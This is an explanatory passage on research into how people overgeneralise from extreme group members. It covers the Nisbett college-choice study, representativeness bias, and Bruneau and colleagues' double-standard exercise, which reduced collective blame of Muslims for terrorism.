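Telling people that an extreme member is unusual may not be enough, since it had so little effect on Hamill's participants. Helping people notice how they got their evidence might work better. Nisbett and colleagues described a student choosing between two colleges. His friends liked one and had many complaints about the other, but he formed the opposite impression after a day at each. About 74 percent of participants said he should follow his own impression. This fell to 56 percent when participants were also told that he had chosen what to see by dropping a pencil on a list, and more of them mentioned how little he had seen. A reporter could make a similar point by stating how many supporters a campaign has and why only one of them is in the news, though an experiment about choosing a college is indirect evidence that this would work.

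Another approach is to stop people from comparing groups. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) found that people treat new evidence about someone as more typical of that person's group than it is. For example, they might read an ambiguous message from a supporter of the campaign as a threat because they associate supporters with threats. The bias disappeared when participants could not contrast one group with another. This is harder to arrange in politics than in a laboratory, because people contrast political groups all the time.

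Reminding people how much members of a group differ may also help. When Nisbett and colleagues instead asked students to list the most common subjects, religions and ethnic backgrounds at a university, the students generalised more from one student. *Inducing perceived group variability triggers the incorporation of counter-stereotypic information* supports using variety to change stereotypes, but its discussion predicts that this would fail for traits people think are essential to a group. People might accept that dockworkers differ in many ways and still not believe that dockworkers are fragile. Someone who thinks violence is a movement's whole purpose may be just as hard to persuade.

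In 2018 the neuroscientist Emile Bruneau and his colleagues Nour Kteily and Emily Falk reported that they had tried many ways of reducing people's tendency in the United States to blame all Muslims for terrorism, and that most had failed. The one that succeeded pointed out people's double standard in blaming Muslims in general for attacks by individual Muslims without blaming white Americans or Christians in general for attacks by individual members of those groups.

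The researchers then turned this into a short exercise. Participants first said how responsible people in their own group were for violence by other members, then answered similar questions about Muslims. They blamed Muslims less and became less hostile in their attitudes and behaviour. The exercise worked better than simply hearing about the double standard.

Bruneau, Kteily and Ana Urbiola (2020) tested the exercise in Spain, comparing it with a similar activity that did not mention the double standard. Participants who did the exercise blamed Muslims less and were less hostile towards them, and both differences remained a month and a year later. A second study also found benefits. Such a brief exercise rarely has an effect that lasts a year, and the comparison makes it unlikely that people had simply become less hostile over time.

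The exercise relies on participants' refusal to accept blame for extremists on their own side. It might not work on people who think all groups should answer for their members, since they have no double standard to correct. It also addresses blame rather than beliefs about risk, so a participant could stop blaming Muslims for an attack and still greatly overestimate how many of them would commit one.
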